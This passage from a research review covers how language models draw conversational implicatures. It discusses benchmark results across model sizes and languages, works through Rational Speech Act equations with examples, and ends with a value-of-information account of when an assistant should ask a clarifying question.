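Television dialogue is scripted, but *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) included recorded telephone conversations. It also tested whether models notice when an implicature no longer holds. For example, Bo offers to help, and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo should conclude that Cai needs someone to buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have found someone by now, Bo should drop that conclusion or at least check.

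Their dataset, ImplicatureX, has 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels it. Of these, 144 come from invented two-turn exchanges and 50 from the telephone conversations. Another 46 are sentences with "some" from the same recordings, and 31 are excerpts from the *Wall Street Journal*. The model reads the words and a proposed interpretation, and answers whether the interpretation is true or false. It counts as recognising the implicature if it gives "true" the higher probability, and as recognising the cancellation if the probability of "true" falls after it reads the follow-up.

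On the invented exchanges, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 0.81 at recognising implicatures, and people scored 0.91. On the telephone conversations, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the large models at 0.60, while people scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 scored 0.44, below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

On the telephone conversations, the effect of model size differed between model families. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 0.78 without reasoning, the same as people, while the 32-billion version scored 0.48. Gemma 3 got steadily worse with size, from 0.70 at 4 billion parameters to 0.56 at 12 billion and 0.46 at 27 billion. Qwen 2.5 got steadily better, from 0.08 at 3 billion to 0.44 at 72 billion.

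Much of this pattern probably reflects how readily each model answers "true", because a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score on the recognition test. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked models whether the interpretation was true given only what they already knew. The table compares those scores with the models' scores when the conversation was included.

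| | Invented, conversation hidden | Invented, conversation shown | Telephone, conversation hidden | Telephone, conversation shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
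| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Without seeing the conversations, Gemma 3 4B called 92% of the telephone interpretations true and Qwen 2.5 3B called almost none true, so their scores with the conversation show little about pragmatic inference. Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher without the conversation than with it. GPT-5.4 scored worse than Llama on the telephone items, but its score more than doubled with the conversation, so it was clearly using what the speakers said. The control also used a differently worded question, so small differences between the columns mean little.

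Prior knowledge is an even bigger problem for "some". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got all 46 items right without seeing the sentence. In one item, the interpretation is that some, but not all, places "nail them for tax", which is probably true whatever the speaker said. A perfect score on such items therefore cannot show that a model drew the inference.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because models had to prefer "true" to "false", while people rated how likely each interpretation was on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted an implicature as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' typical rating, and half of the items those raters saw included a cancellation, so an interpretation that people found fairly likely would count.

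Models did much better at dropping an implicature once they had recognised it. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning recognised 21 of the 50 telephone implicatures and lowered its probability for 20 of those after the cancellation. People recognised 39 and lowered their probability for 36. GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 22 and lowered its probability for 17. The cancellation test is lenient, since any fall counts and a model whose probabilities moved at random would pass about half the time. It is stricter for the GPT models, because the researchers estimated their probabilities from ten answers per question. If GPT-5.4 had already answered "false" all ten times, a cancellation could not lower its score further. This may be why its overall cancellation score on telephone talk was only 0.36, rising to just 0.50 when the follow-up explicitly denied the implicature.

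### Comedy scripts, telephone talk and the choice of models

In one of these studies a model scored above native speakers, while in the other a leading model scored below chance. The results differ partly because the studies tested different strong models. *PILAPS* did not include GPT-5.4, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did not include Gemini-3.5-Flash. The large models tested in both studies did badly in both. Qwen3-32B scored 26 points below people on the English television passages and 30 points below them on the telephone conversations. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gaps were 36 and 18 points.

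The source material also matters, because comedy writers make sure an audience will get a line immediately, while people on the telephone have no audience and often leave the implications of a remark open. In one telephone item, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course." The expected interpretation is that they play golf near home, but the speaker might only be saying where the house is. Even people missed about a fifth of the telephone implicatures.

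The answer format may matter most. A model that rates an interpretation as likely but not certain would pick it from a list of worse ones, but could reasonably answer "false" when asked whether it is true. The much smaller models that Cho tested also did better at comparing interpretations than at judging one alone. GPT-5.4's scores fit this explanation, since it tended not to label interpretations true, with or without the conversation. To check, researchers would need to give the same model the same telephone items in both formats. Until then, GPT-5.4's 0.44 is weak evidence that it misunderstands ordinary speech.

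### The pull of the literal reading

Models tend to make the same kind of mistake regardless of their overall score. Most wrong options in *PILAPS* are labeled with the type of error they represent. The most common error was taking the words literally, which accounted for 79% of models' errors on the English written scenarios, 66% on the Chinese ones, and about half on the television passages.

People make literal errors too, but these are a smaller share of their errors than of the models'. On the English television passages, 54% of the models' errors on irony were literal, compared with 45% of people's. For flouted maxims, the figures were 65% and 60%. The gap was much wider for Chinese irony, at 76% and 15%, although people made only 20 errors on those items.

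Larger models make fewer errors overall, but the share of those errors that are literal interpretations does not consistently fall. On the English written scenarios, Llama made 158 errors with 3 billion parameters and 85 with 70 billion, while the literal share rose from 69% to 84%. In about 13% of its errors, the smaller Llama model chose an option that was merely related to something in the scenario, which the larger one never did. In Qwen3, by contrast, the literal share was lower at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

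In most of these tests, the correct answer is also never the literal one, so a model that makes mistakes for other reasons can appear to prefer literal readings. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) included items in which the speaker meant exactly what they said. Gemini-flash-1.5 got all of those right but only 67% of the items with an implied meaning. On the same two sets, GPT-4o-mini scored 93% and 81%, and people scored 94% and 90%. The study had only 36 items and 20 people, and both models are old, but it shows that the preference for literal readings is more than a general tendency to make mistakes.

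The two reasoning prompts in *PILAPS* had opposite effects on the share of errors that were literal. Asking the model to think step by step raised the share slightly, for instance from 52% to 55% on the English television passages. Asking about the speaker's state of mind (such as what they really believed or intended) lowered it, most clearly on the English written scenarios, where it fell from 79% to 73%. The directions were the same for both languages and both kinds of material.

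These are shares of the remaining errors, so they do not show whether a prompt improved accuracy. On the television passages, asking about the speaker raised average accuracy by 4.6 points across the two languages, while thinking step by step made almost no difference. It helped most on the yes-or-no exchanges, where it added 4.5 points. Neither prompt helped every model, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did slightly worse with each. The most effective wording was an instruction to look beyond the literal meaning, but models that avoided the literal option sometimes chose another wrong one.

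Models can also read too much into a remark. *DRInQ* tests whether models change their interpretation of an utterance when the situation around it changes. In one case, models read a speaker's confident manner as condescending, while people saw someone helping a sibling. Most of the twelve models scored around 60%, compared with 89% for people. People agreed less with one another about indirect offers and requests, the implicatures that matter most to an assistant.

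### Conditionals and scales of different strength

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "If the fish restaurant is full, book the Italian one." Logically, this leaves open what to do if the fish restaurant has a table, but the user clearly doesn't want both. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this kind of inference by giving 25 models and 313 people the same conditionals in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

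In one item, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, he does not mow it, and the question is whether he got the money. People answered "no" to questions like this at least 88% of the time, because they took "if" to mean "only if". In another item, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," and John is not hungry. The expected answer is that there is pizza in the oven, since that does not depend on whether John is hungry, but people gave that answer only 57% of the time.

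Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly kept to the logical meaning of "if". This doesn't settle whether the gains hold in natural conversation or across languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn-type questions and 3% of the pizza-type ones. Eight other models read nearly every conditional as "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest score of all, with 97% on the lawn type and 17% on the pizza type. It achieved this by applying one rule to both types, whereas people distinguished between them.

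Low scores here are not clear evidence of poor understanding. The questions asked whether something was true based on what Mary said, and "it doesn't follow" is a defensible reply. The scoring gave that reply no credit, and it also counted 43% of people's answers to the pizza-type questions as wrong. Morosi and colleagues did not test the effect of model size. Accuracy did not depend on whether a model was open or closed, whether its developer had trained it for reasoning, or whether it used all of its parameters for each word. On the lawn-type questions, GPT-4o kept to the logical meaning of "if", while GPT-4o-mini, sold as the smaller version, usually read it as "only if", so its answers were closer to people's.

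Cho looked for a similar distinction in scalar implicature. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot". Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. Cho took 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", and used GPT-4o to write 100 sentences for each pair. Six models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families, each with at most 7 billion parameters, then judged whether the stronger word was false.

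When models answered questions about the sentences, accuracy generally rose with size in Flan-T5 but not in Qwen2. But accuracy is a doubtful measure here, because it counts "not hot" as the right conclusion from "warm" every time, and people often don't draw that conclusion. When Qwen2 models chose between two interpretations, they scored near the maximum in several conditions by drawing the inference for almost every pair. When they judged one sentence at a time, their accuracy was lower, but their answers varied between pairs, as people's do. When Flan-T5 models judged one sentence at a time, the smallest model's answers varied little between pairs, and the two larger models' answers varied much more. This is modest evidence that size helps models capture differences in the strength of the inference, though these models are now old and small. Cho's measure shows only how much a model's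 answers vary, and a closer test would compare them with the full spread of human answers.

### Languages beyond English

The language of a model's training text can matter more than its size. In *PILAPS*, models from Chinese developers averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese, while Llama and Gemini models averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese. The Llama models account for that drop, since Gemini-3.5-Flash scored about 93% in both languages. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 54.3% in Chinese and Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1%, although the Llama model has more than 17 times as many parameters. The researchers suggest that the gap comes from the amount of Chinese in the training text, and note that only about 8% of Llama 3's text was in languages other than English. They could not separate the effect of training language from the effects of other differences between the model families.

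Morosi and colleagues found almost no difference between the four languages they tested, with average accuracy between 64% and 65% in each. But those languages are closely related and use "if" in much the same way. Some models also answered Catalan questions in Spanish or English.

Implicatures that depend on local custom are a harder test. For *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one, a woman responds to an invitation in Hindi with "Let's see, I'll try", a polite way of declining, but models predicted that she would come. In another, a Tamil mother invites departing guests to stay for a meal by telling them to wet their hands before they go. None of the five models interpreted this correctly.

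The models ranged from 8 to 111 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B, the smallest, did worst on the multiple-choice questions, with about 51%. Above that size, larger models did not always score higher. Gemma-4-31B scored 86%, ahead of Sarvam-105B with 77% and Command-A-111B with 74%, even though Sarvam's developers had trained it specifically on Indian languages. The results for individual languages are less reliable because some are based on fewer than ten questions per phenomenon.

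The literal bias appeared here too. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the literal option 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second task, which gave no list of interpretations, they had to decide whether a statement followed from what someone had said, contradicted it or did neither. Every model scored lower on this task than on multiple choice in every language, and the best averaged 46%. When the statement contradicted what the speaker meant, models labeled it as following 54% of the time and as a contradiction 23% of the time.

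Across the models, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 76.5% when the text was in its native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. Singh and colleagues used Latin letters for their main results because people commonly type these languages that way in everyday messages.

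## Testing models against the Rational Speech Act account

Most of the tests described so far count an interpretation as right or wrong, but listeners are often only partly sure of an interpretation. Someone who hears that some of the guests have arrived will probably conclude that others haven't. Their confidence depends on what they expected and on what else the speaker could have said. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses Grice's account as equations that predict this confidence. Researchers can compare a language model's answers with those predictions and look for the step at which they diverge.

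### The equations

RSA describes a listener who thinks about a speaker, who in turn thinks about a simpler listener. The version below follows Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, except that it gives each utterance a cost where they give it a prior probability. The simpler, literal listener knows only what words mean and what is likely:

L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m)

Here u is the utterance and m is a meaning the speaker might want to convey. L₀(m | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to m after hearing u. ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if u is literally true when m holds, and 0 if it isn't. P(m) is the prior probability of m, before anyone speaks. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be divided by their total to add up to 1.

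The speaker has a meaning in mind and favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to it:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

S₁(u | m) is the probability that a speaker who means m says u. C(u) is the cost of u, such as the effort of saying a longer phrase. The higher the rationality α, the more reliably the speaker picks the best option. The sum is over the alternatives, which are all the utterances the speaker could have chosen. With no costs and α = 1, the right-hand side is L₀(m | u).

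The pragmatic listener then works back from the utterance to the meaning, using Bayes' rule:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

### A worked example

Suppose a host hears that "some" of the guests have arrived. The possible meanings are "some but not all" and "all", and the speaker could have said "some" or "all". The two meanings are equally likely beforehand, neither word has an utterance cost, and the speaker's rationality parameter is 1.

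"Some" is literally true whether the speaker means "some but not all" or "all", so a literal listener who hears it gives each meaning a probability of 0.5. "All" is true only in the second case, so the literal listener gives that meaning a probability of 1. A speaker who means "some but not all" has to say "some". A speaker who means "all" can use either word, but the literal listener is twice as likely to recover the meaning from "all", so this speaker says "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "some but not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

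Now suppose the party started two hours ago, and both listeners begin with a prior of 0.9 that everyone is there. On hearing "some", the literal listener assigns "all" a probability of 0.9. A speaker who means "all" now says "some" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 0.47. The pragmatic listener weighs 0.1 × 1 against 0.9 × 0.47, which gives "some but not all" a probability of about 0.19. Hearing "some" still raises that probability from 0.1, but no longer enough to outweigh the listener's prior. Two people who both reason correctly can therefore interpret the same word differently if their priors differ.

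Other changes to the first example matter as well.

| Change to the first example | Probability of "some but not all" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Prior of 0.9 on "all", both listeners | 0.19 |
| Prior of 0.9 on "all", pragmatic listener only | 0.25 |
| Rationality of 4 instead of 1 | 0.94 |
| Speaker could also have said "some but not all" at no cost | 0.50 |

In the last row the inference disappears, because a speaker who meant "some but not all" could have said so more clearly. Penalizing the longer phrase brings the inference back. RSA predictions therefore depend heavily on which alternatives the researcher includes.

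### What a larger model could improve

A larger model could interpret utterances more like people do because it has better priors, knows word meanings better, has a better sense of what else the speaker could have said, or combines these better. Multiple-choice scores on implicature can't distinguish these explanations, because a wrong answer looks the same whichever component caused it.

Word meanings seem the least likely obstacle for models, at least in simple cases. In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, Jian and Siddharth (2024) asked a language model whether short descriptions were true of pieces of furniture. It was 97.3% accurate on descriptions built by rule.

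RSA used to be hard to apply in practice because researchers had to list the alternatives by hand. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had language models propose the alternatives and used fixed rules for the reasoning. The models proposed good alternatives but judged them less reliably, especially when the theory called for a formal measure rather than an intuitive impression.

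Researchers have tested the remaining two, priors and the inference itself, most directly with prices. A guessing game shows more broadly how all four work together.

### Guessing a point on a scale

*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu et al., 2025) adapts a party game called Wavelength. A clue-giver sees a target number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites and gives a word or short phrase as a clue. The guesser sees the scale and the clue and tries to name the target. For a target of 70 between "hot" and "cold", one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. The dataset, WavelengthEval, has 100 of these problems with 40 human guesses each.

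The researchers tested open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in three sizes each, plus DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model guessed both directly and after reasoning. They then added an RSA step to both methods. This step treats the model's own guesses as the literal listener, has the model invent an alternative clue for each possible target, and applies the RSA equations with equal priors, no costs and a rationality parameter of 1.

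Accuracy rose with size in each family, and the largest models were nearly as accurate as people. The table gives results for eight of the open models with the RSA step included. The step made little difference to their error. "Error" is the gap between the model's average guess and the target. "Distance" is how far, on average, probability would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution of guesses into people's.

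| | Error, direct | Error, reasoning first | Distance, direct | Distance, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.3 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.8 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.1 | 10.5 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.5 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.4 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
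| Qwen3 32B | 11.0 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 12.0 |

Much of the improvement occurs among the smaller models. With reasoning, Gemma gained about four points between 4 and 12 billion parameters and nothing between 12 and 27 billion. In a separate comparison on the same human clues, the average error was 8.98 for people, 9.85 for Qwen3 32B and 8.54 for Llama 3.3 70B. The human figure is a demanding standard because it averages several people's guesses, which cancels out some individual mistakes, and because the researchers had picked whichever clue worked best for human guessers.

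However, the models' guesses were more concentrated than people's. Anything from 60 to 80 is a reasonable guess for "early winter", and people's answers spread over a similar range. A model tends to put most of its probability on one or two values. Its average can be right even though it gives little probability to other reasonable readings.

Concentration may also explain why the RSA step did so little for guessing. If a model has already ruled out nearly every value, the step has little left to reweight. Poor alternative clues don't seem to be the cause, since Llama 3.2 3B's error without reasoning fell only from 22.5 to 22.1 when it used alternatives written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

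Alternatively, the models' guesses may already have been pragmatic, in which case the RSA step applies the same inference twice. Qiu and colleagues read some of the models' written reasoning and found that it often compared alternatives. For example, when Qwen3 32B placed "soup" between "snack" and "meal", its reasoning first mentioned chips and granola bars, then other foods people eat with soup, before it answered 60.

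### Choosing what to say

RSA also predicts what a good speaker would say. In 2024, Jian and Siddharth tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2,940 games, each describing seven pieces of furniture, including one target. They compared the probability the model gave each possible description with the probability given by an RSA speaker that preferred short descriptions. If the target is the only chair, such a speaker favours "the chair" over a full account of its size, colour and direction.

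The model tended to favour fuller, literal descriptions. Its probabilities correlated with RSA's at only about 0.3. Their rankings of the descriptions agreed more closely, at 0.74 when fixed rules determined which descriptions were true and 0.61 when a language model did. Agreement was weaker when the model had generated the alternative descriptions itself. The study found no clear evidence that the model was a pragmatic speaker, but it tested only one small model and had no human speakers for comparison.

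Qiu and colleagues had people guess from a model's clues, which is a more direct test of whether the clues work. Their RSA speaker starts with 32 clues from the model and weights each one by how likely the model was to produce it and how likely the same model, as guesser, is to recover the target from it. The table shows the average error when different guessers used clues from Qwen3 32B, the only model whose clues the researchers tested on people.

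| Guesser | Direct | Direct with RSA | Reasoning | Reasoning with RSA | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |

When people guessed from the model's clues, adding RSA to direct prompting cut the error from 15.48 to 11.92, while reasoning alone cut it to 14.23. On one problem, the target was 60 on a scale from "short" to "long". With direct prompting, the model gave the clue "jeans", which people placed at 84. With reasoning it gave "poem", which they placed at 20, and with RSA it gave "novella", which they placed at 49.

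RSA probably helps here because Qwen3 32B is much better at interpreting clues than at writing them. Its guessing error was close to people's, so it could catch many of its own bad clues before giving them.

Using models as guessers exaggerates the benefit, though. RSA picks clues that Qwen3 32B would understand, so Qwen3 32B unsurprisingly did better with them than with human clues, but people did not. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models give better clues, but that result relies on Qwen3 32B as the guesser. The human clues have an advantage too, since each was the best of six.

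### Exaggerated and round prices

If a friend says that a kettle cost $10,000, you conclude that it was expensive, but not that it cost $10,000. The basic RSA equations cannot produce this reading. The literal listener gives zero probability to any price other than $10,000, so the pragmatic listener does too. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues proved that this holds for every reading that the literal meaning excludes, so basic RSA can't account for irony either.

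In 2014, Justine Kao and colleagues got round the problem by adding the speaker's feelings and goals:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ Σ_g S₁(u | s, a, g) × P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g)

Here s is the true price, and a is whether the speaker is upset about it. The goal g is what the speaker wants to convey, which could be the price, the feeling or both, and could be exact or approximate. Σ_g sums over all these goals. P(s), P(a | s) and P(g) are the priors for prices, for feelings at a given price, and for goals. A speaker who only wants to convey annoyance can name a false price, as long as that price would be annoying. The same equation explains why people hear "$50" as roughly $50 but "$48" as exactly $48. A precise number takes more effort to say, so a speaker who only cares about the rough price would choose the round one.

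In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) gave three models Kao's scenarios about kettles, watches and laptops. They asked about the models' priors and interpretations separately. The table shows how closely the models' answers correlated with people's.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: what the item costs | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
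| Prior: whether that price seems expensive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Interpretation, plain prompt | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Interpretation, RSA-style prompt | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Interpretation, prompt about goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Interpretation, prompt about usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The models had accurate information about what things cost and what counts as expensive, but they still interpreted many exaggerations too literally. They were also more likely to interpret round numbers exactly than precise ones, while people showed a slight tendency the other way.

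When the researchers put the models' priors into Kao's equation, its predictions correlated with people's interpretations at more than 0.9. They concluded that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. This conclusion is probably right, but the comparison favours the equation. The researchers adjusted two of its settings to fit the human data, including one that evens out extreme probabilities, and did not adjust the models' direct answers in the same way. The correlation fell to between 0.76 and 0.80 when they also used the models' estimates of what a speaker would say, so those estimates were less accurate than the models' estimates of prices.

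An RSA-style prompt with a worked example about a toaster clearly helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini but made little difference to Claude. A shorter prompt about usual toaster prices helped all three more. The examples also answered different questions, so this result doesn't show that the speaker's goals are unimportant. The question in the shorter prompt's example was about the toaster's price, as in the test, while the question in the RSA-style example was whether the buyer thought it was expensive.

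### What newer models do

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the price experiment with newer models as part of a collection of 258 psychology experiments. One speaker says a new laptop cost $51. People put only about 19% of their probability on $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 every time, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it. Claude Opus 4.7 put at least 90% on $51 in half of its ten runs and rated every price equally likely in the other half.

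Wu and colleagues chose this example because the models did badly on it. The literal answer is also defensible, since people who say "$51" usually mean it. Across the whole experiment, which gives a fairer picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers explained 39% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of a new group of 30 people explained 79%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the earlier study. The two studies used different procedures, but some improvement seems likely. The newer model, with its built-in reasoning, is at about the level the older one reached with an RSA-style prompt.

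Across all the text experiments, which cover moral judgment and other topics as well as language, larger open models gave more human-like answers. This held after allowing for release date, and newer open models were not clearly better than older ones of the same size. The best of the 50 models explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% for people themselves.

When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers still varied much less than those of different people. The variation was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus, so greater capability evidently does not make models' answers as varied as people's.

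The models predict human disagreement more accurately than their own repeated answers reproduce it. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how a group of people would answer in text experiments, the typical gap between its prediction and the real spread of answers was 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. The gap for its repeated answers was 0.29. A developer who wants to know whether a sentence has several plausible readings would do better to ask the model how people would interpret it than to ask repeatedly what it means and see whether the answer changes.

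### Judging apt language and producing it

Qwen3 32B's weakness at writing clues fits a wider pattern. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, April 2026) compared how well 14 models judge whether language is appropriate with how well they produce appropriate language. One task used questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?", where a good answer points out that there is no king. Another tested whether models choose the more specific word where it fits, as in "the sun" rather than "a sun". The last was a logic task in which models completed or checked a conclusion.

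Many models were better at judging answers than at producing them. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its own answers but judged over 30% of answers correctly. On word choice, Qwen3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate as a judge than as a producer, and the smaller Qwen3-8B was 39 points more accurate. The gap was generally smaller in the larger commercial models. Two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always produced the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging word choice.

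Judging an example correctly also did not guarantee producing the right language for it. GPT-4o chose the right word in 64% of the cases it had judged correctly and in all of the cases it had judged wrongly.

Part of the gap comes from the design. In the false-assumption task, the judge was told what the false assumption was, while the producer had to notice it unprompted. Some models also ignored the required answer format. Only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments in the logic task were readable, so its low score there does not measure its logical ability. Two of the three tasks were in German, and none tested implicature. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that recognises a tactful or informative reply will write one.

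### Partners who know different things

RSA usually assumes that speaker and listener share the same priors and the same list of alternatives, but colleagues often don't. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested language models on a building task in which each model knew something the others did not. Three "directors" each see one side of a structure made of toy blocks and instruct a "builder", who has 20 turns to copy it. Some games start with part of the structure already in place.

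When GPT-4.1-mini played every role and everyone could see all three views, the team raised the share of correctly placed blocks by only 10 percentage points. When each view was private, the gain was 6 points. A single builder who could see everything raised the share by 62 points, but the simulator also offered that builder three suitable moves on every turn, so poor communication doesn't explain all of the drop from 62 to 10.

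The researchers also told the builder either to take instructions at face value or to think about them in terms of Grice's maxims. In some games, the builder could use a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure. With the tool, the advice about maxims raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points when GPT-4.1-mini also played the directors, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When the newer GPT-5.4-mini played the directors, the advice made almost no difference (8.4 points against 7.9). VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model's instructions were clear enough for a literal listener. Without the tool, thinking about the maxims didn't help.

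Performance depended on which maxim the director broke. Inaccurate descriptions hurt it most, followed by instructions about a wall that was already finished. Long messages hurt it less, and giving two instructions at once had almost no effect. A stronger builder could turn more of the inaccurate descriptions into legal moves, but those moves were no more likely to be correct. Better pragmatic inference can help a builder interpret a clumsy instruction, but it can't correct an error about something only the speaker can see.

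### Whether a match shows RSA-like reasoning

A model could match an RSA prediction without doing anything like the calculation. In the first worked example, a model that had learned to treat "some" as "not all" about three-quarters of the time would give the right answer. It would fail only when the prior changed and the answer should have dropped to 0.19. Morosi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with conditionals. Some models always used the same interpretation, which the researchers attributed to rule-following rather than human-like reasoning.

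A better test is to change one factor in the RSA equations and see whether the model's answer changes as they predict. Tsvilodub and colleagues came close to this in the price study by comparing each model's interpretations with what RSA predicts from that model's own priors. The highest correlation was 0.635, for GPT-4o-mini, so the models weren't consistently combining their priors in the way RSA describes. Wu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with newer models, so Gemini's answers could have improved because of better reasoning about speakers or for some other reason.

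Written reasoning is more suggestive evidence. Qwen3 32B's reasoning about clues often resembles RSA. For example, it rejected "neon" as too colourful and "concrete" as too dull before settling on "sunrise". But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and it can't explain the good guesses that models make without writing anything. Even when researchers build the reasoning steps into a system, accurate results don't show that every step works. The hybrid systems of Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke were highly accurate overall, although some of their components produced poor judgements.

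A mismatch with RSA is also hard to interpret. RSA's predictions depend on the utterance costs, the rationality parameter and the set of alternatives, all of which researchers choose. The model Jian and Siddharth tested might have looked more pragmatic with a different list of alternative descriptions. RSA is also a theory of how people interpret language, so a model that departs from it could still be right about what a speaker meant.

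How a model reaches its answer matters most when an inference turns out to be wrong. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) contrasts RSA, which keeps literal and pragmatic meaning separate by design, with language models that learn pragmatic behaviour directly from data. In RSA, a listener who learns that the speaker chose words carelessly can return to the literal meaning. A language model's design does not guarantee that it can do the same. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models learn much of pragmatics from text but still benefit from explicit reasoning in some cases. Their results support this, since the RSA step added little to guessing but clearly improved the clues.

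## Recognising an ambiguous request and deciding whether to ask

An RSA listener assigns a probability to each meaning, but an assistant must also decide what to do. Suppose a user asks for a table "next Saturday" and the assistant thinks the coming Saturday is the more likely reading. It could book that day, book it and say which date it chose, or ask before booking.

To respond well, the assistant has to notice that the request has several readings or lacks information, judge how likely each reading is, and then decide whether to answer, state an assumption or ask. A failure at any step can look the same to the user, who gets a table on the wrong Saturday. The model needs to get better at interpreting requests if it never noticed the other Saturday, or at deciding how to respond if it noticed and booked anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient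 Information* (2026) therefore uses separate rates for detecting a missing condition and for holding back from a direct answer.

### What a question is worth

Decision theory offers a standard for the last step. The value of asking is the expected utility of acting once the meaning is known, minus the expected utility of the best guess now:

Value of asking = Σₘ P(m) × maxₐ U(a, m) − maxₐ Σₘ P(m) × U(a, m)

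Here m is a possible meaning, P(m) is its probability, and U(a, m) is how well action a serves a user who meant m. In the first term, the assistant learns the meaning before choosing the best action, while in the second it must choose one action without knowing the meaning. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant should ask when this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking, including the user's time and effort.

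Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 4, and the two readings have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the likelier reading has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5. Knowing the meaning would give 1, so asking is worth 1.5. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the best guess gives 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75, and asking is worth only 0.25. If a question costs 0.5, the assistant should ask in the first case and answer in the second. (This assumes that the assistant has to act on one of the readings. If it could do nothing at no cost, that would beat guessing in the first case, and asking would be worth 1.)

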